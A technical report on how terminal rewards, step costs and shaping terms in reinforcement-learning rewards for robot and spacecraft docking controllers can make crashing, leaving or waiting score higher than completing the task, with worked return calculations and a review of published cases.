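# How success bonuses, crash penalties, time limits and shaping rewards combine in learned robot control

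## How a robot controller learns from a reward, and the docking task used as the example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program tries an action, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that lead to high scores become more frequent. Roboticists use it for legged machines, robot arms and spacecraft that manoeuvre close to one another. The engineer specifies what counts as a good result and leaves the algorithm to find a way to achieve it, which helps when the physics is hard to model. Most training happens in simulation, because an untrained controller does things that would break real hardware.

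Engineers call the scoring rule the reward function. A robot's reward function typically combines a bonus for finishing the task, penalties for crashing, running out of time and using fuel, and small rewards for progress along the way. At each step, the training algorithm receives only the sum of these parts, so anything the designer wants but leaves out of the sum has no influence on what the robot learns.

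### States, actions and the return

The *state* is a description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a spacecraft approaching another it can be as little as a position and a velocity. The *action* is the command the controller sends next, for instance how hard to fire each thruster, and the *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In current practice the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers. (Strictly, the network receives an *observation*, which may leave out part of the state or rescale it. In the docking example the two are identical.)

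Time advances in *steps*. At each step the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the reward function returns a *reward*, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to whatever condition ends it.

What training maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes it as

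$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 and usually just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^3$, about 0.73, to the return. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally however late they come. Training maximises the expected value of $J$, its average over random starting positions and over the randomness that the policy itself uses to try things out.

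Designers choose $\gamma$ as part of defining the problem. With PPO, a training algorithm described below, Hamilton uses $\gamma = 0$ for balancing a pendulum and $\gamma = 0.988633$ for docking a spacecraft. When researchers evaluate a finished policy, they commonly add up the rewards without discounting and call that sum the return as well, so the return in a results table is not quite the quantity that training was meant to increase.

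The approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising an expected return. Even if this is true, it means only that a suitable reward function exists, and does not help in writing one.

### How a critic steers the updates

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. If a craft brakes at step 400 and docks at step 700, the docking bonus by itself gives no hint that the braking mattered. *Actor-critic* methods deal with this by training two networks together. The actor is the policy. The *critic* estimates, for any state $s$, the return still to come from there, written $V(s)$, and after each step the algorithm can compare that estimate with what happened:

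$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta$ means the step went better than the critic estimated, so the update makes that action more likely in that state, while a negative $\delta$ makes it less likely. The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is an estimate of all later rewards, and using it in place of the rewards themselves is called *bootstrapping*. When a docking or a crash ends the episode, no rewards remain, so the term is zero. *Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is an actor-critic method that runs the current policy for a batch of steps, combines the $\delta$ values over the steps that follow each action, and then updates the policy under a clipping rule that limits how much each update can change it. For docking, Hamilton ran 100 rounds of 10,564 steps, a little over a million steps. After training, the actor controls the vehicle without the critic, but during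 training a bad estimate from the critic pushes the policy the wrong way.

### Four kinds of reward term

The controller receives a *terminal reward* once, at the step that ends the episode. This reward is a *success bonus* $B$ for completing the task, a *crash penalty* of size $C$ for a collision, a fall or some other failure, or a *timeout penalty* of size $K$ for reaching the time limit without success.

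A *step cost*, written $c$, is an amount subtracted from the reward at every step for time, fuel, effort or distance from the goal. Spacecraft engineers measure fuel use by *delta-v*, the total change in velocity that the thrusters have produced, so the step cost for fuel is often a fixed amount per metre per second of delta-v. A *shaping term* is extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning, most often for getting closer to the goal. A penalty for breaking a rule, such as a speed limit, applies at each step where the robot breaks it, and the episode continues.

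Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, train a controller on a docking reward that combines a success bonus, a crash penalty, a time penalty and a shaping reward. The controller receives +1 for docking and −1 for crashing. It loses 0.01 at every step, to make it finish quickly, and another 0.01 for every metre per second of delta-v. The shaping term rewards each metre of approach, at a rate that rises as the craft gets near. The controller also loses 0.01 per step for each metre per second above a speed limit that tightens with proximity. Adding up terms like these, each multiplied by a fixed weight, gives a *weighted sum*, the usual way of turning several objectives into one reward.

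The same event can fall into different categories in different tasks. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a collision as a broken rule. The controller receives a penalty at every step on which the docking port is inside the target's boundary, and the episode continues until the craft docks or time runs out. In the tasks that Hamilton and co-workers use, a collision ends the episode. Ending the episode stops all the other reward terms from accumulating, which can change which behaviour is best.

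Of all these terms, only the success bonus describes the task itself, but it is hard to learn from on its own. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and random thrusting almost never moves a craft across 100 metres of space and then slows it down in the right place. If the bonus is the only reward, those early episodes all score zero. The critic learns to estimate zero everywhere, $\delta$ is close to zero at every step, and the algorithm cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, remark that when rewards are sparse, meaning given only at rare events, a policy that explores too much may never learn what the goal is. They were commenting on their results and did not measure this effect, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The 2020 six-degree-of-freedom paper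 uses the same reasoning to justify its guiding term, which gives the policy a clear signal to follow at every position from the first episode.

A success bonus can be enough without shaping if the learning algorithm is more complicated. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, trained a spacecraft controller with terminal rewards that depend only on success or failure. The training added a high-level policy that sets intermediate targets for a low-level one, and hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at reaching wherever the craft ended up. Over 100 simulated trials, the final position error was about 2.75 m, comparable to that of a conventional controller.

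Designers add a crash penalty because the success bonus doesn't distinguish a collision from a harmless near miss. They add a fuel penalty because the bonus is the same for two approaches of equal length, even if one uses more fuel. Each addition makes sense, but it also creates a new gain or loss, and a policy can collect the gain or avoid the loss without docking.

### The 2022 docking task

The running example, docking, comes from the 2022 ablation study, co-written by a member of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. This one examined *run time assurance*, a filter that monitors the controller's commands and replaces unsafe ones, and used docking in two and three dimensions as a test problem. The docking problem belongs to a longer line of work. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space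 Program* (2025) describes a series of docking problems from the laboratory's programme, followed by problems in which one craft inspects another.

An active craft, the *deputy*, has to reach a passive one, the *chief*. The deputy has a mass of 12 kg and can produce up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) describe the simplifications behind this kind of model in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. The model treats both craft as point masses, so it ignores their orientation. It also assumes that the chief follows a circular orbit and that the distance between the craft is tiny compared with their distance from the Earth.

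Under those assumptions the relative motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation. A deputy above or below the chief tends to drift further away, one to the side of the orbital plane tends to fall back towards the plane, and one moving within the plane follows a curved path. These orbital effects are weak at docking range. At 100 m, the outward acceleration is more than two hundred times weaker than the acceleration from full thrust. Momentum matters more because there is no drag, so the deputy has to use its thrusters to remove whatever speed it builds up on the way in before it arrives.

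Each episode starts with the deputy at rest, at a random place 100 to 150 m from the chief. The policy receives the position and velocity and outputs a force along each axis. When the deputy comes within 20 m of the chief, it docks if its speed is under 0.2 m/s and crashes otherwise. The episode also ends if the deputy moves more than 200 m from the chief, reaches 1,000 steps, or exceeds a limit on control use.

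A docking radius of 20 m is loose, and Hamilton and colleagues reduced it to 10 m in their 2024 version. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a related two-dimensional benchmark for formal verification. That benchmark has a docking radius of 0.5 m.

Two of the physical settings have to be inferred from the 2022 paper. It prints the thrust bound in metres per second squared, the unit of acceleration, but it defines the action as a force and its equations divide that force by the mass, so the bound has to be 1 newton. It gives no step length, but its equations add one second's worth of velocity to the position at each step, so the step is one second and the time limit is a little under 17 minutes. The 2024 version states both values, 1.0 N and one second.

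The reward is short enough to print whole:

| What happens | Reward | Kind of term |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy docks (within 20 m, at most 0.2 m/s) | +1 | terminal, success bonus $B$ |
| Deputy crashes (within 20 m, faster than 0.2 m/s) | −1 | terminal, crash penalty $C$ |
| Deputy passes 200 m | −1 | terminal, failure |
| Deputy exceeds the time or control limit | −1 | terminal; for time, timeout penalty $K$ |
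| Deputy gets closer to the chief | +0.0125 per metre | shaping |

The sign in the last row is also an inference. The paper writes the term as 0.0125 times $\Delta d$, the change in distance, without saying which distance is subtracted from which. If $\Delta d$ were the new distance minus the old, the term would reward the craft for retreating. Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, defines its own progress reward as the previous distance minus the current one, which is positive on approach. The docking term must also reward approach, because policies that dock in about nine episodes out of ten score around +2 in the evaluations of Hamilton and colleagues, and a bonus of 1 cannot produce that score alone. The penalty for retreating is therefore 0.0125 per metre.

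Some configurations in the study add penalties for breaking a rule. One penalty is 0.001 for each step on which the run time assurance filter intervenes. The other applies to each step above the speed limit, and is 0.1 plus 0.1 for every metre per second of excess. This limit is presumably the tighter of the study's two, which is 0.2 m/s plus roughly 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, or about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The paper's reward table uses the symbol that its text gives to a flat ceiling of 10 m/s, but a craft with this thrust, starting from rest 150 m out, could reach only about 6 m/s by the docking boundary. The plain configuration trains without either penalty, but the evaluation scores include both, so a score can contain penalties that the policy never received in training.

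The table has no per-step penalty for time or fuel; the only penalty for using either is the −1 for exceeding a limit. The people who built the simulated environment set these values early in its development, and they differ from the ones in the published benchmark. Hamilton and colleagues add that those values were meant for PPO, which they ran with a discount factor of 0.988633.

A policy can end an episode by docking, crashing, leaving the area or running out of time, and it gains or loses a little reward with every metre it travels. Each of these rewards and penalties seems reasonable on its own, but training pushes the policy towards whichever behaviour has the highest discounted total, even if the designers intended a different one.

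## Which ending pays best: comparing docking, crashing, waiting and leaving

Before training, an engineer can check which ending a reward favours by calculating the return for each possible ending and seeing which is largest. The calculation requires only the reward table and a rough idea of how many steps each behaviour takes, so it doesn't need a simulator.

### The return of each ending

Suppose the controller pays a step cost $c$ at each of $n$ steps and then receives a terminal reward $X$. Its return is

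$$G=-c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})+\gamma^{n}X=-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^{n}X$$

Here $X$ is $B$ for docking, $-C$ for a crash and $-K$ for reaching the time limit. The docking task penalizes leaving the area as much as crashing, so $C$ covers both. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same expression, with different letters, for an episode that reaches a goal or an obstacle.

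Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the formula shrinks to $X-cn$:

| Ending | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|
| Docking after $n$ steps | $B-cn$ |
| Crashing or leaving after $m$ steps | $-C-cm$ |
| Waiting until the time limit $T$ | $-K-cT$ |

Both the discounted and undiscounted totals are useful. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) leave out discounting when they check reward functions for self-driving cars. They treat the undiscounted sum as the proper description of an episodic task, and discounting as an aid to learning that nearly all the papers they reviewed use. On that view, the undiscounted totals show whether the designer has ranked the outcomes sensibly, while the discounted totals show which outcomes training will favour. In the docking task, the two rankings differ.

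### Failing at once or carrying on without success

Take a policy that cannot yet reach the goal. If it fails immediately, its return is $-C$. If it carries on for ever, it pays $c$, then $\gamma c$, then $\gamma^2 c$, and the payments add up to $c/(1-\gamma)$. Failing at once therefore has the higher return when

$$C<\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is $100c$, so crashing immediately is better whenever the crash penalty is less than 100 times the step penalty. With $\gamma=0.999$, the right-hand side is $1000c$. Without discounting, the total penalty for continuing grows without limit unless a time limit ends the episode, in which case the total to compare with $C$ is $cT+K$.

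The same threshold decides whether a policy that is bound to crash gains by putting the crash off. Postponing it from step $t$ to step $t+1$ changes the return by

$$\gamma^{t}\,[(1-\gamma)C-c]$$

Delaying a crash by one step shrinks the crash penalty by a fraction $1-\gamma$ but adds one more step penalty. If the reduction is smaller than the added step penalty, the best time to crash is as early as possible.

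Zhou and colleagues turn this into a design rule, which in this report's notation is $-C<-c/(1-\gamma)<B$. They prove that under such a reward, no policy can reach the goal sooner than the optimal one without also hitting obstacles sooner, or hit obstacles later without also reaching the goal later. The right-hand inequality always holds when $B$ is positive and every step is penalised, but the left-hand one is easy to violate. Their example is a small grid with a goal square and a lava square, where $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. These rewards correctly rank lava as the worst square and the goal as the best, but they break the rule because wandering for ever gives a total discounted reward of −9, while falling into the lava gives −1. The policy that maximises this reward is poor both at reaching the goal and at avoiding the lava.

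Zhou and colleagues also drew 1,000 rewards at random, all with lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. For 90.5% of them, some other policy improved, in the same sense, on the policy with the highest return. That share depends on the range they drew from, so it is weak evidence of how often engineers get this wrong, but it shows that putting the outcomes in the right order is not enough. The rule is stricter than necessary, since a grid reward of −1 for lava, −0.1 for ordinary squares and +1 for the goal still gives a good policy, even though it sits exactly on the boundary, where wandering for ever gives the same return as entering the lava.

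Real rewards vary from step to step, and a crash often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, allow for both. In their set-up the controller loses $C$ at every step after a crash, for ever, so the crash costs $C/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If the ordinary reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unavoidable crash happens within $H$ steps, then safe actions are always better when

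$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

If every ordinary reward is $-c$, this reduces to $C>c$ per step, or a total of $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is the threshold above. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, the total penalty has to exceed about 121. It is so high because the proof covers the worst case, in which the doomed policy collects the highest reward until it crashes and the safe one collects the lowest reward forever. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

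Penalising distance from the goal at every step is a common way to accidentally make ending the episode early score higher than continuing, because the penalty is largest at the start, when the policy is furthest from success. *From Orbit Matching to Docking* (2026), a spacecraft rendezvous paper, rewards the change in error rather than its size, partly because a per-step error penalty can favour ending the episode quickly.

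### A risky attempt or an early crash

Most policies in training are neither hopeless nor reliable. Suppose an attempt takes $n$ steps, succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise ends in a crash at step $n$. Without discounting its expected return is $pB-(1-p)C-cn$. A policy that crashes at an earlier step $m$ gets $-C-cm$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the attempt is better when

$$p>\frac{c\,(n-m)}{B+C}$$

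Suppose the success bonus $B$ and crash penalty $C$ are both 1, a careful approach takes 500 steps, and a crash takes 50. With a step cost of 0.001, attempting to dock is better than crashing early if the attempt succeeds more than 22.5% of the time. With a step cost of 0.01, the threshold is 225%, which no policy can meet. A policy that docks every time gets −4, while one that crashes at step 50 gets −1.5. At this higher step cost, raising the bonus to 10 lowers the threshold to 41%, and shortening the approach to 150 steps while keeping the bonus at 1 lowers it to 50%.

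Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give nearly the smallest possible example, and it involves no uncertainty. From the start, the policy can reach an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two, and every step gives a reward of −1. Without an added penalty, the unsafe route returns −1 and the goal route −2. The best policy therefore goes straight into the unsafe state unless the reward for entering it is below −2. A trained policy did something similar in preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot-arm study. Its episodes ended on collision, and it came to collide every time.

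### A risky attempt or waiting for the time limit

A policy can also avoid the crash penalty by doing nothing. Waiting until the time limit returns $-K-cT$, so the attempt is better when

$$p>\frac{C-K-c\,(T-n)}{B+C}$$

With no timeout penalty and no step cost, the threshold is $C/(B+C)$, which depends only on the crash penalty when the bonus is 1. To beat waiting, an attempt has to succeed 50% of the time at $C=1$, 91% at $C=10$, and 99% at $C=100$. A policy early in training succeeds far less often than that, so a penalty the designer added for safety can make staying away the best available behaviour.

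Knox and colleagues use the same calculation to assess how much risk is acceptable under a reward function, and call the break-even probability an indifference point. For nine published driving rewards, they compared staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Under seven of them, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return. They then added successful trips and calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Under all nine rewards, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

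The two uses of the threshold conflict. A reward with a 91% threshold breaks even when about one attempt in eleven ends in a crash, a rate nobody would allow for a real spacecraft. Yet under the same reward, a beginner that succeeds half the time scores better by staying away. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to heavy collision penalties. They suggest starting from a policy that already performs well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

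Setting $K$ equal to $C$ removes the reason to wait. The numerator becomes $-c(T-n)$, which is never positive, so an attempt with any chance of success is better than waiting. *Sight Over Site* (2025), on robots that inspect objects with a camera, uses this arrangement: running out of its 100 steps costs the same as a collision. But crashing and waiting also compete with each other. An early crash at step $m$ beats waiting when

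$$C<K+c\,(T-m)$$

If $K$ equals $C$ and every step carries a penalty, however small, a policy with no chance of success always gets a higher return by crashing at once. In the inspection task, rewards for facing and approaching the target may offset this incentive.

*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) avoids both problems in a non-robotic optimisation task. The policy loses 1 each time it calls a computationally intensive simulator, up to a budget of $L$ calls. If the episode fails after $l$ calls, the policy also loses 1 for each of the $L-l$ unused calls, plus 1 more. Every failed episode therefore totals $-L-1$, just below the worst possible success, and the policy gains nothing by failing early or late. A docking task could do the same by penalising a craft that crashes at step $m$ for the $T-m$ steps it avoided.

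The formula for waiting assumes that the penalty per step is the same whether the robot moves or stands still, which is false when the penalty is for fuel or effort. If the penalty is $c_1$ per step for moving and $c_0$ for waiting, the threshold becomes $(C-K+c_1n-c_0T)/(B+C)$. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes simulated pedestrians whose only reward is the negative of the energy they use. Walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing, so standing still is the best policy unless the time limit is more than twice as long as the walk. The paper adds a penalty for pedestrians who have not arrived, equal to the estimated energy the rest of the walk would have taken.

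Discounting weakens the case for setting $K$ equal to $C$. With no step cost, the discounted threshold is

$$p>\frac{C-\gamma^{\,T-n}K}{B+C}$$

If an approach in the docking task takes 311 of the 1,000 steps allowed, the timeout penalty arrives 689 steps later than a crash would have, and discounting shrinks it to about 0.0004 of its size. With $B$, $C$ and $K$ equal to 1, the threshold returns to 50%, as if there were no timeout penalty. To cancel the effect of discounting, $K$ would have to be about 2,600 times as large as $C$.

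### The docking task from 125 metres

In the plain 2022 docking reward, only the terminal rewards and the shaping term count. The figures below follow from the paper's reward table and equations of motion. Hamilton and colleagues did not calculate or measure them.

A craft that starts 125 m out travels 105 m to the docking boundary at 20 m and collects $105\times0.0125$, or 1.31, in shaping rewards. If it docks, the bonus of 1 brings its undiscounted return to 2.31, and if it arrives too fast and crashes, the penalty of 1 brings it to 0.31. Sitting still until the time limit gives −1. Leaving gives −1.94, because the craft loses 0.94 for retreating 75 m and another 1 for the penalty.

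These totals agree with the study's measurements where they can be compared. One group of policies docked in 93% of evaluation episodes and had an average return of 2.14. Docking with a return of 2.31 in 93% of episodes contributes about 2.14 to the average, and failed episodes and occasional speeding penalties should change that by only about 0.1.

Discounted returns depend on how long each behaviour takes. Full thrust accelerates the craft at 1/12 m/s², so it covers 105 m in about 50 seconds and reaches the boundary at 4.2 m/s, about twenty times the docking speed. The shaping rewards it collects on the way have a discounted value of 0.90. The crash penalty arrives after 50 steps, when $\gamma^{50}$ is 0.56, and the return is $0.90-0.56$, or 0.34. The same method gives the rest of the table:

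| Behaviour from 125 m | Steps | Undiscounted return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust for half the distance, full braking for the rest, then dock | 71 | 2.31 | 1.33 |
| Approach at the distance-dependent speed limit, then dock | 311 | 2.31 | 0.45 |
| Full-thrust dive, then crash | 50 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Approach at a steady 0.21 m/s, then dock | 500 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| Sit still until the time limit | 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.00001 |
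| Leave at full thrust | 42 | −1.94 | −1.30 |

The calculations are for a craft that moves smoothly in a straight line along one thruster axis and never exceeds the limit on control use. They ignore orbital drift. A craft directly ahead of or behind the chief on the same orbit would stay in place without thrust, but elsewhere it would need a little thrust to hold its position. The calculation for the approach at the speed limit starts the craft at full speed. Allowing for about five seconds of acceleration lowers the return from 0.45 to 0.43.

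Without discounting, the three ways of docking are equally good and far better than anything else. With discounting, one of them still has the highest return, so crashing is not optimal, but the dive now has a higher return than the 500-step docking. A steady-speed docking matches the dive's return if it takes about 350 steps, or 0.3 m/s, and any slower approach has a lower return. In the 500-step docking, the success bonus adds only 0.003 to the return measured from the start, and nearly all the rest comes from shaping. Discounting slightly raises the dive's return, because the crash penalty comes at the end and shrinks more than the shaping rewards do.

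The reward also fails the test that Knox and colleagues apply to cars. Presumably any operator would prefer a craft that stays where it is to one that hits its target at 4 m/s, but the crash has the higher return in both columns. The shaping term adds 1.31 to a crash and nothing to waiting. This outweighs the crash penalty, so the dive has a higher return than waiting even if it never succeeds, and there is no break-even probability to calculate. The crash would have a lower return than waiting only if $C$ exceeded 2.31 without discounting, or about 1.6 with it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition under which shaping adds the same amount to every behaviour. That condition requires a correction at the end of the episode, which this reward lacks.

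These returns are all calculated from the starting point, but the policy chooses again at every step, and discounting restarts from the craft's current position. Ten steps from the boundary, the bonus and the penalty both count at 89% of their full size, so braking matters a great deal. The craft can therefore learn from the reward to slow down in time, provided that training brings it to the boundary often enough at a speed from which it can still brake.

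### What changing one term does

If the study's speeding penalty applies to the distance-dependent limit, it lowers the fast dash's score from 1.33 to about −8 and the dive's to about −9. The approach at the speed limit still scores 0.45, now the highest of the six behaviours, and sitting still rises to third, just behind the 500-step approach.

The trained policies differ in the same direction. Hamilton and colleagues used PPO to train four batches of ten policies in two dimensions with the plain reward and four with the speeding penalty. With the plain reward, the batches averaged 261 to 385 steps per episode, 126 to 144 of which breached a safety limit, and docked in 20% to 47% of episodes. With the penalty, they averaged 697 to 771 steps, with about one breach per episode, and docked in 68% to 93% of episodes. These averages mix docked and failed episodes, so they cannot be matched to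 single rows of the table. The penalised policies also took far more than the 311 steps possible within the speed limit, so they had not found the best behaviour under their own reward.

The speeding penalty lowered some returns and left others unchanged, which is why the ranking changed. The ranking depends only on the differences between the endings' returns, so adding 5 to every return or multiplying every return by 10 preserves it, though the multiplication can affect how well the critic learns. Adding 5 to the reward for every *step* can change the ranking, because long episodes then gain more than short ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that adding a constant to each step's reward can change the best policy unless all episodes have the same length. Hamilton and colleagues use this effect deliberately in their pendulum task, where they add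 5 to every step's reward so that most rewards are positive and the policy does not gain by ending the episode early.

Each of the four main terms enters more than one comparison. The table shows which side benefits when a designer raises one term and leaves the others alone, without discounting:

| Larger value of | Attempt or early crash | Attempt or waiting | Early crash or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
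| Success bonus $B$ | attempt | attempt | no change |
| Crash penalty $C$ | attempt | waiting | waiting |
| Timeout penalty $K$ | no change | attempt | early crash |
| Step cost $c$ | early crash | attempt | early crash |

A designer who corrects one fault at a time can end up switching the policy back and forth between crashing early and waiting. If the policy crashes early, a larger crash penalty makes waiting relatively more attractive. If the policy then waits, a larger timeout or per-step penalty makes an early crash relatively more attractive again.

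The success bonus is the only term that favours the attempt in both comparisons without making either of the other endings more attractive. With a crash penalty of 10 and no timeout penalty or step cost, the break-even chance of success is 91% for a bonus of 1, 50% for a bonus of 10 and 20% for a bonus of 40. In principle, the designer can therefore pick the success rate at which trying should become worthwhile and solve for $B$. In the docking task, however, discounting reduces even a bonus of 40 to 0.13 at the start of a 500-step approach.

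## Why a policy learns to fail early, and the usual remedies

Break-even probabilities assume that the policy can already carry out every behaviour being compared. An untrained policy cannot, and it learns from whichever endings it happens to reach. In most robot tasks, random actions lead to failure far more often than to success. Training can therefore produce an *early-termination preference*, a tendency to end the episode by failing because continuing would bring a larger total penalty. This can happen even when success would earn the highest total reward.

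### How training moves a policy towards the exit

Take a simplified docking task in which every step costs 0.02 and leaving the permitted area ends the episode with a penalty of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the time limit is long and carries no penalty. A craft that neither docks nor leaves has a return of about −2, which is the $-c/(1-\gamma)$ of the previous section. A craft that leaves after $n$ steps has a return of $-2+0.99^{n}$:

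| Steps until the craft leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.01 |
| 10 | −1.10 |
| 50 | −1.39 |
| 100 | −1.63 |
| never | −2.00 |

An untrained policy loses 0.02 at every step and gains nothing, because its random thrusting almost never docks the craft. Some episodes run long and lose close to 2. In others, the craft drifts over the boundary, takes the penalty of 1 and loses nothing more. The critic is trained on these results, so it assigns higher values to states near the boundary than to states far from it.

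Those estimates then steer the policy. Suppose the critic's estimate is −1.60 at the craft's current position, −1.55 one step further out and −1.65 one step further in. The outward step gives

$$\delta=-0.02+0.99\times(-1.55)+1.60\approx+0.046$$

and the inward step gives about −0.054. The update makes outward thrust more likely and inward thrust less likely, even in an episode where the craft never reaches the boundary.

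As the policy thrusts outward more, episodes get shorter and the craft spends fewer steps near the chief, so the already small chance of docking by accident shrinks further. The random variation in the policy's actions usually shrinks during training as well. Eventually the craft leaves almost every time, and the critic has no data from which to learn that docking earns a reward.

### A wrong reward or a missed success

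A policy can learn to leave early for two different reasons. Suppose a competent craft could dock in 200 steps or leave in 40, and leaving has a return of −1.33. With a success bonus of 1, docking has a return of −1.60, so leaving early is the best policy and more training will only make the craft better at it. With a bonus of 10, docking has a return of −0.39. Leaving is then a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would do better.

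Until the first docking, the training data are the same under both bonuses, so an engineer cannot tell from the learning curve which fault is present. The engineer can find out by running a simple hand-written controller that completes the task and adding up its discounted rewards. If the total is lower than that of the policy that fails early, the reward is wrong. If it is higher, the reward at least ranks the two correctly, and the problem is that training has not found a way to complete the task.

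In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, robotics researcher Irpan (2018) considers poor local optima much more common than rewards whose best policy is unwanted. In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed learned to move along on its back. He guesses that the robot found through random exploration that falling forward was better than standing still, and that every later improvement started from the fall. Running would have earned more reward, but the robot had stopped trying anything close to it.

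### What researchers have reported

Much of the evidence that robot policies learn to prefer early termination comes from researchers' remarks about how they arrived at a reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to walk. The reward was forward speed minus small penalties for joint effort and impact forces, and an episode ended if the robot's centre of mass dropped too low. They added a constant to every step's reward, 0.2 for the two-legged robot and 0.05 for the four-legged one, because the penalties might otherwise lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. They did this as a precaution and report no run without the constant. They added none in a third task, getting up from the floor, although its reward is never positive. The centre-of-mass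 rule applied only to walking, so a robot on the floor had no comparable way to end the episode early.

Irpan also repeats a coworker's story about training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to reach, and the final policy walked out of bounds immediately. Irpan calls the account second-hand and had not seen a video of it. The story fits the mechanism, but it includes no numbers and does not show whether leaving was the best policy or a local optimum.

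Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, trained a deputy spacecraft to fly around a chief spacecraft and view 100 points on its surface. The reward gives up to 1 for inspected points and another 1 for completing the inspection. It subtracts 0.02 for each metre per second of delta-v, and it subtracts 1 if the deputy crashes, runs out of power or goes more than 800 m away. Early in the work, policies that had not yet learned to inspect anything left the permitted area instead of incurring the delta-v penalty. In response, Dunlap and colleagues added 0.001 to the reward at every step for the first 3,000 seconds, roughly the minimum time needed to finish the inspection.

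Calculations from the published reward suggest that the exit penalty of 1 was ample for a trained policy but too small to keep an untrained one in the area. The policy acts every 10 seconds. If it fires at random along all three axes, at half thrust on average, it uses 1.25 m/s of delta-v per step and loses 0.025 in reward. After 40 steps, or just under seven minutes, it has lost as much reward by burning fuel as it would by leaving. A trained policy uses only about 11 m/s over some 300 steps, which loses it about 0.0007 per step.

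The same figures suggest that leaving was a local optimum. Trained policies scored 2.15 on average, and the added reward can account for at most 0.30 of that. Without it they would still have scored about 1.85, compared with −1 or less for leaving. This assumes the other reward terms were the same when the failure appeared, which Dunlap and colleagues do not say. They say the per-step reward "seemed" to be a better signal than the exit penalty, but they report no comparison with and without that reward.

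Hao's robot-arm study, *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026), reports the most complete collapse, in preliminary runs where hitting either of two pillars ended the episode. The policy trained without an extra penalty for coming close to a pillar eventually collided in 100% of episodes. Hao gives this as the reason the main experiments let episodes continue after a collision. He provides no data from the preliminary runs, does not state their collision penalty, and does not test what caused the collapse.

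The policy could have produced this result by learning to end episodes early. In the main experiments, the penalty for each step is 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, with another 0.2 for a step in collision. When the goal is 0.3 m away, the ordinary penalty is 0.35 per step before any reward for progress. If the preliminary runs used the same values and a collision ended the episode, the extra 0.2 for colliding would be less than the penalty for continuing for one more step. The task layout could also explain the result, because the straight line from the start to any goal passes through at least one pillar. A policy that moved straight towards the goal, as the distance term encourages, would hit a pillar every time and never reach the success bonus. Raising the collision penalty well above the total penalty for a full episode would help to separate the two explanations, since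 it would remove the gain from ending early.

### The hidden form: a terminal value of zero

A policy can learn to end episodes early even without an explicit reward for doing so, because the learning algorithm counts everything after the end of an episode as zero. If all the other rewards are negative, every state before the end has a negative value, so zero is the highest value available and the policy has an incentive to end the episode. If they are all positive, zero is the lowest value and the policy has an incentive to keep the episode going. These incentives apply whether the episode would end in success or failure.

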